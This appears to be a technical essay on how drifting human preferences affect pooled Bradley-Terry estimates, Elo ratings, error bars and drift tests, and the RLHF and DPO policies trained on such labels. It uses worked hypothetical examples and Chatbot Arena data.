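Direct votes and results against shared opponents disagreed more for related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of 7,797 direct votes, but the indirect results implied 60.3 per cent. In general, the log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times the difference between their scores. Changes in the models' standing over time don't explain this, because the figure was still 1.36 when every model had a separate score for each week. The fitted gap between two related models therefore depends on how often they meet each other and how often they meet other models. But when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, the leaderboard order barely changed.

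However, a slope close to 1 is an average over many pairs, and individual pairs can still deviate from it. A small distortion is enough to swap two models with nearly equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) makes the related point that removing a few votes can change the order at the top.

For reward models, the evidence is less direct. Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models of the same kind, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them on the same questions, with labels from a separate reward model. Accuracy ranged from 74 to 82 per cent. The two datasets focused on safety were the least well connected to the test questions, by the paper's measure, and gave the lowest accuracy. The datasets also differ in their labellers and subject matter, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of which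 pairs people compared. It did not vary when people compared them.

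## Does the estimate settle if preferences keep changing?

The pooled estimate settles if the mix of preference states in the file settles. The limits calculated so far relied on this, because each period had a fixed share of the labels. When preferences keep changing, the shares can keep changing too. As labels accumulate, the estimate may then settle, drift slowly from one value to another, or oscillate forever.

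### A moving target

Statisticians deal with this by giving up the fixed limit. Let g_i be the distribution that generated label i, and f_u the model with utilities u. After n labels, the target u*_n is the value of u that minimizes the average KL divergence so far:

(1/n) Σ KL( g_i ‖ f_u ), with one term for each of the first n labels

The target, u*_n, is the pseudo-true parameter for the pool of the first n labels, so random variation in individual labels doesn't affect it. By the theorem, the gap between the estimate and u*_n shrinks to zero as n grows, whether or not u*_n has a limit.

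The lecture notes *Modes of Convergence* explain that an average of observations from different distributions may not converge to a fixed value, but may instead get ever closer to a bounded sequence of non-random numbers. With a single pair, Ruth's observed win rate for the formal answer gets ever closer to the average of her win probabilities so far. The log-odds of these two quantities also get ever closer, as long as that average stays away from 0 and 1.

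For models in general, White and Domowitz (1982), in *Misspecified models with dependent observations*, extended the theory to dependent data, and White's later monograph collected the results. Gonçalves and White (2002), in *Maximum Likelihood and the Bootstrap for Nonlinear Dynamic Models*, give the version for a moving target, which does not assume that the distribution stays the same over time. Labels may also depend on each other, provided the dependence fades quickly enough as they get further apart.

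A permanent random change would violate that last condition. If a coin toss on the first day permanently fixed Ruth's taste, all her labels would depend on the toss, and her win rate would never approach the average over heads and tails. We can avoid this problem by taking her actual history of preferences as given and treating only the individual choices as random.

The proof compares the average log-likelihood in the data with its expected value. Suppose the two differ by at most ε at every possible u. The estimate's expected log-likelihood can then be at most 2ε below the target's, because the average in the data may be ε too high at the estimate and ε too low at the target. A uniform law of large numbers gives an ε that shrinks to zero, and Shalizi notes how heavily White's book relies on such laws. Roschitsch (2022), in *A Note on M-Estimation for Time Series*, writes out the 2ε step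 for a fixed limit, and it works equally well for a moving one. If Ruth's true pooled win rate is 65 per cent and ε is 0.001, the estimate must be between roughly 62 and 68 per cent.

The last step needs the minimum to stay sharp as n grows, and preference data can easily break this condition. Suppose labellers compare one poem with one recipe 100 times in the first month, and afterwards compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes. Those 100 labels become a vanishing fraction of the data but remain the only evidence about how poems rank against recipes. Any sampling error in them stays in the estimate, even after a million more labels.

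### Regular alternation

Suppose Ruth's utility difference between the formal and the casual answer alternates between 3 and −1, changing every 100 labels. After the first 100 labels the target is 3, and after 200 it is 0.45, the limit when each value accounts for half the labels. After 300 it is 0.97, because Ruth favoured the formal answer in two of the three blocks. Each new block is a smaller share of the file, so the swings shrink towards zero. At 1,900 labels the target is 0.53, and at 19,900 it is 0.46.

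The estimate converges here even though preferences never stop changing. It would also converge if preferences followed daily or weekly cycles in a project that runs for years. The blocks don't have to be equally long. If their lengths were 100, 200, 300 and so on, each block would still shrink relative to the total, and the estimate would still converge to 0.45.

### One permanent change

If Ruth changes her mind once and never changes back, the label share of the old state goes to zero, and the estimate converges to the new utility difference. But this can take a very long time. Suppose she gives 10,000 labels with a difference of +2 and then switches to −1:

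| Labels since the change | Target of the pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.55 |
| 5,000 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 |
| 16,500 | 0.00 |
| 50,000 | −0.53 |
| 100,000 | −0.73 |
| 294,000 | −0.90 |

The sign turns when the new labels outweigh the old. In the old state the formal answer won 38.1 percentage points more than half the time, and in the new one it wins 23.1 points less than half, so

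0.381 · 10,000 = 0.231 · m, which gives m ≈ 16,500

These waiting times grow in proportion to the number of labels collected under the old preference. Had Ruth changed her mind after 1,000 labels, the estimate would have changed sign after about 1,650 new ones. Collecting more data before a change therefore makes a fixed model slower to reflect it. The theorem gives the correct limit of −1, but the estimate gets close to it only if Ruth keeps her new preference for hundreds of thousands of labels.

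### Steady movement

Now let the difference rise at a steady pace from 0 to 4 over the whole project. The pooled win rate is the average height of the logistic curve between 0 and 4:

p̄ = ( ln(1 + e⁴) − ln 2 ) / 4 = 0.831

The fixed model's log-odds are 1.59. This is below 2, the midpoint of the movement from 0 to 4, because pooling shrinks the estimate, as it did for two periods. Ruth's difference is now 4, so she picks the formal answer 98 per cent of the time, but the fixed model predicts 83 per cent. The estimate would also be 1.59 if her difference had moved from 4 down to 0.

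Collecting more labels over the same change in preferences makes the estimate of 1.59 more precise, but continuing to collect them as preferences change further changes the target. The target is 2.60 when the difference reaches 10 and 3.33 when it reaches 20. It grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the difference, so it falls further and further behind the difference itself.

In this case, the win rate also approaches 1. If the difference grows by 4 every 10,000 labels, Ruth will pick the casual answer about 1,730 times in total, however long she continues, and nearly all of those choices will come early. The estimate depends on that count, so if she happened to make 35 more of these choices than expected, which would be ordinary chance variation, the estimate would permanently be about 0.02 too low.

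### Blocks that double in length

The estimate never settles if each new block is large compared with everything before it. This happens, for example, when the formal answer's win probability alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 from one block to the next, and the blocks contain 100, 200, 400, 800 labels and so on.

| Labels so far | Win probability in the latest block | Pooled win rate | Target of the pooled estimate |
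|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 1.39 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 0.400 | −0.41 |
| 700 | 0.8 | 0.629 | 0.53 |
| 1,500 | 0.2 | 0.400 | −0.41 |
| 3,100 | 0.8 | 0.606 | 0.43 |
| 6,300 | 0.2 | 0.400 | −0.41 |
| 12,700 | 0.8 | 0.602 | 0.41 |

At the end of a block, about two thirds of all labels come from the current state. The pooled win rate is then close to 0.6 or 0.4, so the estimate swings between about +0.41 and −0.41 forever. A team that stopped at 6,300 labels would rank the casual answer first, and a team that stopped at 12,700 would rank the formal answer first. Both would have a large sample and an estimate very close to its target.

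Faster growth makes the swings wider. If each block is ten times as long as the one before, the current state ends up with ten elevenths of the labels, and the estimate swings between about +1.07 and −1.07.

Tastes are unlikely to follow such a schedule exactly, but something similar happens when a project grows quickly. If the number of labels doubles every year, about half of them always come from the latest year. A year-long change in taste can then move the estimate as much in the tenth year as in the second.

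### Updating after every label

A rating can also be updated one label at a time, without refitting the whole file. In the Elo system, the winner of a comparison gains η·(1 − p) and the loser loses the same amount, where p is the winner's probability of winning under the ratings before the update and η is the step size. An upset therefore moves the ratings more than an expected result does.

Tang and colleagues point out that this is gradient descent on the log-loss, taken one label at a time. For steps that shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the labels, a standard theorem then gives

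(total log-loss of Elo) − (total log-loss of the best fixed utilities) ≤ (3/2)·G·D·√T

T is the number of labels, G is the largest possible slope of the loss from one label (at most √2), and D is the width of the region of allowed ratings. The left-hand side is called the regret. The bound divided by T goes to zero as T grows, so Elo's average loss can't stay above that of the best fixed utilities by any constant margin. The theorem makes no assumption about where the labels come from, so it covers every kind of drift.

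But the best fixed utilities in hindsight are, by definition, the maximum-likelihood fit to all the labels, which is the pooled estimate. When preferences drift, matching that estimate may be a weak standard. If Ruth's utility difference between two answers alternates between +2 and −2 in equal shares, the best fixed model predicts 50 per cent every time, for an average loss of 0.693. Someone who always guessed 50 per cent would have no regret but would never know which answer she currently preferred. Predictions based on her current utilities would have an average loss of 0.365.

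The bound is also loose at realistic sample sizes. Tang and colleagues found that ratings stayed between −5 and 5, which makes D ten times the square root of the number of players. For their Chatbot Arena data, with 129 models and about 1.49 million votes, the bound permits an excess loss of about 0.20 per vote. Elo's loss was 0.661, only 0.032 better than a coin toss, so the bound alone would have allowed Elo to do much worse than a coin toss.

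The better argument for Elo is that it predicts well in practice. Tang and colleagues compared it on six datasets with a method that tracks a separate win rate for every pair, and Elo had the lower loss on five. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, where the data covered only 27 types of deck with thousands of games each. Their explanation is that a model with few parameters learns quickly, which matters more than its poor fit when each player has few games. In a simulation with 1,000 players of changing strength and uneven matchmaking, Elo still predicted reasonably well, while the predictions of a richer model that gives each player several numbers got considerably worse.

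### What the step size decides

A low average loss doesn't show what the rating is at a given moment. Tang and colleagues argue that Elo eventually converges to the same solution as a fit to all the data. That is reasonable if labels keep coming from one distribution, or from states that alternate quickly, but it can't hold for the doubling blocks, where that fit has no limit. In general, whether the rating settles depends on Elo's update steps.

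If Ruth's choices count as 1 for formal and 0 for casual, label number t moves their running average 1/t of the way toward that label's value. Updating the win rate with a step size of 1/t therefore reproduces the pooled estimate exactly, including its slow response to change.

Steps of 1/√t shrink much more slowly. Tang and colleagues suggest a step of √(N/t) for N players, which for two options is about 0.014 after 10,000 labels. If Ruth's difference then drops from +2 to −1, the rating difference should change sign after about 170 labels, compared with 16,500 for the pooled estimate. If each block is twice as long as the last, a rating with these steps would spend most of each long block near Ruth's current preference, because the number of labels it needs to adjust grows only as √t, while block length grows in proportion to t. If her preference alternated quickly and regularly, the rating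 would end up close to the pooled limit.

With constant steps, the response time no longer depends on how much data came before. At η = 0.01 the sign turns after about 240 labels, whether the old preference lasted for 10,000 labels or a million. The price is that the rating never settles, even if Ruth never changes her mind, since each new label moves it by up to 0.01 per option. For a small step, the variance of the rating difference works out at about η, which here means a typical error of 0.1. Cutting η to 0.001 reduces the error to about 0.03 and lengthens the response to 2,400 labels. (Tang and colleagues cite a proof by the probabilist David Aldous that Elo ratings have a unique stationary distribution, even if no Bradley-Terry model is correct. The ratings keep moving, but the long-run pattern of their movement is stable.)

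When Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to a Bradley-Terry fit, recent votes therefore stopped counting for more than old ones.

### When the fit changes the preferences

So far, Ruth's preferences have changed independently of the model. If a fitted system influences what people later prefer, or chooses which pairs they compare next, the target depends on the estimate. The estimate can then settle only at a value that produces data whose best fit is that same value. Suppose Ruth's difference would be 0.5 without the system, and each unit of fitted difference adds 0.5 to it because she gets used to the answers she is shown. A team that repeatedly refits the model to fresh labels gets 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. At 1, the model predicts her choices perfectly, but half of her preference comes from the system's influence. If each unit added 1.5 instead, the estimates would grow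 without limit. *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines this kind of equilibrium for people who learn with a misspecified model: they act optimally given their beliefs, and their beliefs minimize KL divergence from the data that their own actions generate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same feedback in machine learning and calls a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. It proves that repeated refitting converges to a stable model if the data depend weakly enough on the model and the loss is smooth and strongly convex. A stable model may not have the lowest loss after people have responded to it, and it may not describe well what Ruth would have wanted without it.

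## What do error bars and tests of fit reveal about drift?

Error bars reveal almost nothing about drift, and tests of fit detect it reliably only when the labels have dates. A standard error measures how far the pooled estimate is likely to be from its limit, so it can be tiny even when that limit describes nobody's preferences. Without dates, a test can detect drift only if no single set of utilities can match the pooled win rates.

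### What a standard error covers

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its target when the same data collection is repeated many times. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Software normally calculates the standard error from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum. If J is minus the second derivative there, the variance of the estimate is 1/J, so a sharper peak means a more precise estimate.

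This shortcut works only if J equals another quantity, V, the variance of the log-likelihood's first derivative. The two are equal when the model is correct, but as Shalizi notes, the equality generally breaks down when it isn't. The variance of the estimate is then

J⁻¹ · V · J⁻¹

With several utilities, J and V are matrices, and the product is called the sandwich covariance because V is in the middle. To estimate V, one squares each label's contribution to the first derivative and sums the squares, which assumes the labels are independent.

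Sandwich standard errors can make an interval wider or narrower than the usual ones do. In one of Geyer's examples, the interval narrows from between 4.33 and 5.41 to between 4.48 and 5.27. Andreas Buja and colleagues note that in theory the two kinds of standard error can differ by any amount in either direction.

Both intervals are centred on the same estimate and are intervals for the pseudo-true parameter. Suppose Ruth's utility difference between the formal and the casual answer is 3 in half of 1,000 labels and −1 in the other half. The pooled estimate converges to 0.45, and the usual standard error is 0.065, so a typical interval runs from 0.32 to 0.58. This excludes both of her actual differences and their average, 1. With a million labels, the interval would narrow to 0.446 to 0.455.

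*On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) points out that the sandwich estimator is unlikely to help much when a model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is badly wrong, a better standard error doesn't bring the estimate closer to what Ruth wanted in either period.

### Three standard errors for 1,000 labels

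Even as a measure of sampling error, 0.065 may be wrong. The right figure depends on how the two preference states came to be in the file:

| How the labels arose | Standard deviation of the formal answer's wins | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| State drawn at random for each label | 15.4 | 0.065 |
| Exactly 500 labels from each state | 11.0 | 0.046 |
| 20 blocks of 50, with a state drawn at random for each block | 77.2 | 0.32 |

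The formal answer wins about 611 times on average in all three cases. Its standard error is the standard deviation of its wins divided by J, which is 1,000 · 0.611 · 0.389, or about 238.

In the first case, each label is an independent draw with a 61.1 per cent chance of a formal win. The variance of the number of wins is also 238, so V equals J and the usual formula is right.

In the second case, the number of labels from each state can't vary, so the only randomness is in Ruth's choices within each state. The variance falls to

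500 · 0.953 · 0.047 + 500 · 0.269 · 0.731 ≈ 121

In the third case, luck affects whole blocks. A block has about 47.6 formal wins in one state and 13.4 in the other, which is 17.1 above or below the average. Squaring 17.1 and adding the ordinary variance within a block gives a variance of about 298 per block, or 5,963 for all twenty.

The ordinary sandwich gives 0.065 every time. If p̂ is the observed win rate, a formal win contributes (1 − p̂)² to the estimate of V, and a casual win contributes p̂². Over n labels, that adds up to

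V = n·p̂·(1 − p̂)² + n·(1 − p̂)·p̂² = n·p̂·(1 − p̂) = J

The sandwich therefore reduces to the usual formula, however the labels arose.

To correct the third case, the analyst has to group the labels by block and add up the errors within each block before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction reinforce each other. This makes V about 25 times as large and the standard error five times as large. Resampling methods have the same problem. Resampling individual labels, as Tang and colleagues did with individual games, following Chatbot Arena's procedure, gives a standard error of 0.065. Resampling whole blocks gives roughly 0.32.

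Twenty blocks is a small sample for estimating a variance. Guido Imbens and Michal Kolesar recommend routinely adjusting the degrees of freedom when using robust standard errors. With 20 equal blocks, the adjustment raises the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval from 1.96 to about 2.09.

Grouping can change the conclusion. With a standard error of 0.065, the estimate is almost seven standard errors above zero, and Ruth's overall preference for the formal answer looks certain. With a standard error of 0.32, the estimate is only 1.4 standard errors above zero, and the casual answer would come out ahead about 7.5 per cent of the time if the process were repeated with new random blocks. White warned that standard significance tests are invalid when the model is misspecified.

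Frauen and colleagues note that popular leaderboards base their intervals on a Bradley-Terry model, and they construct intervals that don't depend on that model. But their method assumes independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't account for blocks either.

Whether 0.32 is the right figure also depends on whether the file is supposed to represent other periods, because 0.32 includes uncertainty about which states Ruth happened to be in. For the history that occurred, only her individual choices are random. If that history had ten blocks of each state, the standard error around its target would be 0.046. With only two long periods, nobody could estimate the broader uncertainty with any confidence, because two blocks give very little information about how much blocks vary.

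### What undated labels can show

With two options and no dates, drift leaves no trace, because a fixed model can match any pooled win rate.

With three options, drift can make the Bradley-Terry model fit poorly, because the pooled log-odds of A over B and of B over C may not sum to those of A over C. A likelihood-ratio test checks this by comparing the Bradley-Terry model with one that gives each pair its own win rate, which has one more free parameter. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two fitted models' log-likelihoods. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, and exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

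In the earlier example, the utilities of the formal, plain and casual answers change from (3, 1, 0) to (−1, 1, 0), with equal numbers of labels for every pair and year. The best Bradley-Terry fit loses 0.0038 in log-probability per label, so the misfit adds 0.0076 per label to the test statistic. For an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the model at the 5 per cent level, the misfit must add about 7.85 in total, which takes about 1,030 labels.

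Smaller drift is much harder to detect. If the formal answer's utility falls from 2 to 0 instead of from 3 to −1, the test needs about 8,300 comparisons for the same chance of rejection. If the utility falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the test needs about 108,000. The gap in the log-odds shrinks roughly with the square of the drift, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of that gap, so halving a small drift multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about sixteen.

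This test can't detect some drift, however large the drift is. When Ruth compared A with C only in the first year and B with C only in the second, the model matched both win rates exactly. The test statistic is then zero in every sample where the estimate exists, and knowing the dates of the comparisons doesn't help detect the drift.

Another way to look for misfit is to test predictions on labels left out of the fit. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) compares the Bradley-Terry model's loss on such labels with the loss from using each pair's observed win rate, and treats a higher Bradley-Terry loss as evidence of possible misspecification. In Ruth's three-option example, the win rates should start to predict better on average after about 130 training labels. Before that, estimating a third number adds more error than it removes. A direct test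 for drift must leave out labels from a later period, because a random selection has the same mixture of years as the rest of the file.

White proposed a more general check, the information-matrix test, of whether V and J differ by more than chance would explain. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, by Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana, shows that for choices among several options, the test resembles a check of whether the prediction errors have the variance the model implies. The original version proved unreliable even in fairly large samples, and few people use it now. *Generalized information matrix tests for detecting model misspecification*, by Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016), found that newer versions performed well for logistic regression in the larger samples it tested.

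The test doesn't get around the lack of dates. In a Bradley-Terry model with a separate utility for each option, a pair compared n times contributes

n · (p̂ − m) · (1 − 2m)

to the difference between V and J, where p̂ is the pair's observed win rate and m is the fitted one. The contribution is zero whenever the model matches the win rate, so with two options the test can never reject. With three, it uses the same misfit as the likelihood-ratio test.

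### What dates add

If the analyst knows when each label was collected, the simplest test is to fit separate utilities to each period and compare the total log-likelihood with that of the pooled fit. In Ruth's three-option example, fitting each year separately raises the log-likelihood by about 0.207 per label. By the same kind of calculation as before, about 23 labels would give an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the pooled fit. The chi-square approximation isn't accurate for so few labels, but a few dozen should be enough, compared with about 1,030 without dates.

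This test can also reject when nobody's preferences have changed. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, a new comparison schedule can change the fitted utilities even though every win rate stays the same. A safer test compares each pair's win rate between the two years. In Ruth's example, this adds one degree of freedom and raises the requirement only from about 23 labels to 27. However, it works only for pairs compared in both years.

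The date of a change is often unknown, but testing many dates and reporting only the most significant result produces false alarms. Twenty independent tests at the 5 per cent level would give at least one false rejection 64 per cent of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the risk is lower, but a valid test still needs a higher threshold than a test of one date chosen in advance.

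Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, developed a method for estimating when preferences changed. It considers every way of dividing the record into consecutive stretches, fits a Bradley-Terry model to each stretch, and chooses the division with the lowest total loss, including a penalty for each stretch. The boundaries between stretches are the estimated dates. They prove that, with high probability, the method finds the right number of changes and places them accurately, provided that the changes are large enough and far enough apart. With high probability, it also reports no change when there was none.

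The requirement depends on the length of the shortest stretch times the square of the smallest change, measured as the distance between the old and new lists of utilities. If the smallest change is half as large, each stretch must be four times as long. Doubling the number of options also makes the required stretch about four times as long when all pairs are equally likely. Li and colleagues argue that finding the date of a single change halfway through the record takes about as much data as testing for a change at a known date, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

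Their method assumes that changes are sudden and that pairs are drawn at random from a fixed set. Gradual drift violates the first assumption, and choosing pairs according to earlier answers violates the second. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (2024) considers the same problem for data with covariates, which would suit reward models that score options by their features.

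### Tests on eight real datasets

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on seven datasets from games and sports and on 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena votes. They randomly split each dataset in half and estimated every player's rating from the first half. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the second half twice, once on its own and once with the two players' ratings from the first half as extra variables. If the model is correct, the extra ratings shouldn't improve the fit more than chance would. They also randomly swapped the order of the players to remove any first-move advantage, and scaled up the chi-square distribution by a quarter to allow for the large number of players.

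This version of the test did not reject the model for Chatbot Arena or Hearthstone. For those two, the researchers built different extra variables by learning two numbers for each player from the first half and multiplying them across the pair. These products can represent some cyclic patterns.

They ran a second test because matchmaking may depend on earlier results, which would make the two halves dependent. Its extra variables are the players' Elo ratings just before each game. The table gives the results for an Elo step size of 0.01. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

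| Dataset | Statistic, random halves | p-value | Statistic, earlier Elo ratings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 150.0 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.66 | 0.23 |
| Chess | 2,020.1 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 6,622.52 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Tennis | 37.3 | below 10⁻⁴ | 524.77 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scrabble | 142.2 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 174.52 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| StarCraft | 775.8 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.19 | 0.12 |
| Go | 193,411.2 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 52,931.15 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
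| Chatbot Arena | 73.1 | 0.001 | 872.28 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hearthstone | 49.0 | below 10⁻⁴ | 69,433.52 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

With a step size of 0.08, the second test rejected the model for all eight datasets, with every p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

Two of these results need some caution. The first Chatbot Arena statistic doesn't match its p-value. Under the scaled distribution, a statistic of 73.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, while a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a statistic of about 17. Either would be a clear rejection, even allowing for the failed first attempt. The large Hearthstone statistic is harder to believe. Over 62,453 games, it implies that earlier ratings reduce the average log-loss by at least 0.56, but giving each side a 50% chance already has a log-loss of only 0.69, and the best prediction method in the same paper had a loss of 0.685. The data came from a table of matchups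 between types of deck, so the file may not list the games in the order people played them.

A small misfit can also produce a large test statistic. If the Chatbot Arena figure of 73.1 is right, the two extra variables improved the log-probability by only about 0.00005 per vote, roughly an eightieth of the misfit in Ruth's three-option example. But those variables may capture only part of the misfit, and in Ruth's case even a small misfit accompanied a complete reversal between two answers.

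### What a rejection can't distinguish

The random-halves test doesn't test for drift directly, because each half contains games from the whole period. The test based on earlier Elo ratings is more sensitive to drift, because if a player improves, their current rating contains information that a single average strength doesn't. But the null hypothesis of the Elo-based test is still a fixed Bradley-Terry model, so the test can also reject when win rates are constant but don't fit that model.

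Disagreement between people can produce the same misfit as drift. If Ruth's second-year labels had come from Omar, with the same win rates, every test on the undated file would give the same result. Even a test that used dates would detect a change, although neither person had changed their mind.

Cyclic preferences are another possible explanation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) concerns a weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, namely that the options can be ordered so that each beats those below it at least half the time. Tang and colleagues note that such conditions are hard to test in most real datasets because most pairs of players never meet. Even a clear violation wouldn't prove that any person has cyclic preferences, since pooling data from three periods, each with a consistent ranking, can produce a cycle.

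Telling these causes apart requires knowing who made each comparison and when. If the same person's win rates on the same pairs differ between periods, that person's choices have changed. If different people's win rates differ within one period, they disagree. If one person's log-odds aren't additive within a period too short for drift, neither drift nor disagreement between people explains the misfit. But detecting a misfit as large as the one in Ruth's pooled data would take about 1,030 comparisons from that person in that period.

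## Whose preferences does a system trained on the pooled estimate serve?

A system trained on the pooled estimate generally serves no particular person's preferences. The estimate converges to the best fixed forecast of a label drawn at random from the archive, so the system learns to produce outputs that score well against the archive as a whole. These outputs also suit the labeller's current preferences, or a fair average of her past ones, only under conditions that drifting data often fail to meet.

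### Four readings of the limit

In the example of Ruth's formal and casual answers, the utility difference is 3 in the first year and −1 in the second. She gives the same number of labels each year, and the pooled estimate converges to 0.45. Someone could read 0.45 as what Ruth wants now, as her utility averaged over time, as the result of a vote among her labels, or as a forecast of one of those labels.

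The pooled estimate of 0.45 has the wrong sign for what Ruth wants now. With two options, the estimate converges to her current utility difference only if the old labels make up a negligible share of the data or the earlier win rates happen to average out to the current one. The pooled fit can still rank options correctly when it gets the size of the difference wrong. It ranks one option above another if Ruth preferred it in every period, each option has its own utility, and she compared all pairs equally often within each period.

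The pooled limit is close to Ruth's average utility when drift is small and the comparison schedule stays the same, but this average weights each period by its number of labels rather than its length. Suppose a project collects 9,000 labels in its first month, while Ruth's utility difference is 3, and another 1,000 over the next eleven months, while it is −1. Her average difference is −0.67 over the year and 2.60 over the labels, and the pooled limit is 2.03. Reading the limit as an average over time therefore also requires labels to arrive at a steady rate. A unit of utility must also mean the same thing throughout, which we can't check from the labels.

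With two options, the limit agrees with a majority vote, because it is positive exactly when more than half of the labels favour the formal answer. With three or more, it ranks options by Borda count if all pairs are equally common, so an option can win a majority against every rival and still come second. If the schedule of comparisons is lopsided, the limit can even rank one option above another that beat it in most of their direct comparisons and that Ruth preferred in both years. Each label counts as one vote, so a month with ten times as many labels has ten times as many votes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences to answers that people give without having any preference, but the likelihood counts them all equally.

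Only the reading of the pooled estimate as the best forecast holds for any drift and any schedule, as long as the limit exists. "Best" means that no fixed Bradley-Terry model has a lower average log-loss on the archive's mixture of pairs and periods. This reading follows from the decomposition of the KL divergence that Pukdee and colleagues prove for any distribution of comparisons. The best forecast can still be poor, as it was when every predicted win rate was off by 33 percentage points.

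The pooled estimate is also a poor forecast of Ruth's next label. On her archive, predicting 61 per cent for the formal answer gives an average log-loss of 0.668, slightly better than the 0.693 from predicting 50 per cent. On her new labels, where the formal answer wins only 27 per cent of the time, the same prediction has a loss of 0.822, which is worse than predicting 50 per cent.

### From a small difference to a near-certain answer

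A utility difference of 0.45 is a mild preference, and a system that acted on it mildly might not bother Ruth much, but training tends to exaggerate the preference.

Developers usually train a language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, often the same model before preference training. The trained model's probabilities are called its policy, π, and the objective is

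average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model's policy and τ is the strength of the penalty (many papers write it as β). To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( r(a)/τ ) / Z

where r(a) is the reward of answer a and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

τ · ln Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give the formula in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* and point out that it requires a model that can represent every possible distribution over answers.

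With two answers, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(d/τ), where d is the difference in reward. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, d is 0.45 and τ is 0.1, the odds on the formal answer become e^4.5, or about 90 to one. The system then gives the formal answer 98.9 per cent of the time, although Ruth would now reject it in 73 per cent of comparisons.

| Penalty τ | Formal answers, trained on the pooled difference of 0.45 | Formal answers, trained on the current difference of −1 |
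|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | below 0.01% |

At a penalty of 1, the policy reproduces the win rate that the reward implies. As the penalty shrinks, the size of the reward difference matters less and its sign matters more, and drift can reverse the sign. The share of labels from each year then has a large effect. With τ at 0.1, the system gives the formal answer 26 per cent of the time if the first year supplied 30 per cent of the labels, 85 per cent of the time if it supplied 40 per cent, and 98.9 per cent of the time if it supplied half.

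The trained system's answers also depend on the reference model. If the reference model gave the formal answer only once in a thousand times, the trained system would give it about 8 per cent of the time, although that answer still has the higher reward. Wills and colleagues make this point about a measure they call contextual preference accuracy, which counts how often training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other one. A system can do well on this measure and still give the preferred answer less often than the other. Training can also make both answers rarer if a third becomes more common.

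### What a restricted policy adds

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, relies on the formula for π*. A real language model can't represent every distribution over possible answers, so it can't express every reward.

Gopalan and colleagues show that, among the rewards the policy can express, DPO finds the one closest to the true reward in KL divergence, weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair. The pooled limit results from the same kind of projection, and drifting data involves both projections. The preference states have no common set of utilities, and the policy may be unable to express even the best compromise between them.

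One might expect the combination to be messy, but the two projections fit together exactly. Write Δ for the difference in reward between the two answers in a pair. The average log-likelihood for that pair is

p̄·Δ + ln σ(−Δ)

The pooled win rate p̄ appears only as a multiplier of Δ, so the loss summed over all pairs depends on the data only through each answer's total share of wins. The pooled limit u* reproduces those totals, as the score equations require. Replacing the pooled win rates with the ones u* predicts therefore changes the loss only by a constant, whatever rewards the policy can express. If u* is finite and contains a separate utility for every answer to every prompt, DPO on Ruth's drifting labels produces the same policy as DPO on unlimited labels from an imaginary person whose fixed utilities are u*. Gopalan and colleagues' theorem for fixed preferences then applies with u*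 in place of the true rewards.

Their example shows how much harm the restriction can do even when nothing drifts. Three responses have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the reference policy gives each of them a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, θ. Raising θ multiplies the weight of the middle response by e^θ, divides the weight of the best response by e^θ, and leaves the worst response's weight unchanged. Nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst one. The middle response usually wins these, so training raises θ, which makes the best response rarer even though few of the comparisons included it.

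Suppose, for example, that the other comparisons are too few to matter and the penalty is 1. The fit then sets θ to 1. The best response falls from 33 per cent of outputs to 9 per cent, and the middle one rises to 67 per cent. The average true reward drops from 2 to about 1.85, so training has made the system worse by the standard of the person whose labels it used.

In two-stage training, a separate reward model first learns from the labels, and the policy then maximizes its score. This can't push the average reward below its starting value, but it can lower Ruth's current utility if the reward is a pooled estimate. In the two-answer example, counting the casual answer as zero, moving from an even policy to 98.9 per cent formal answers lowers her average utility from −0.5 to −0.99.

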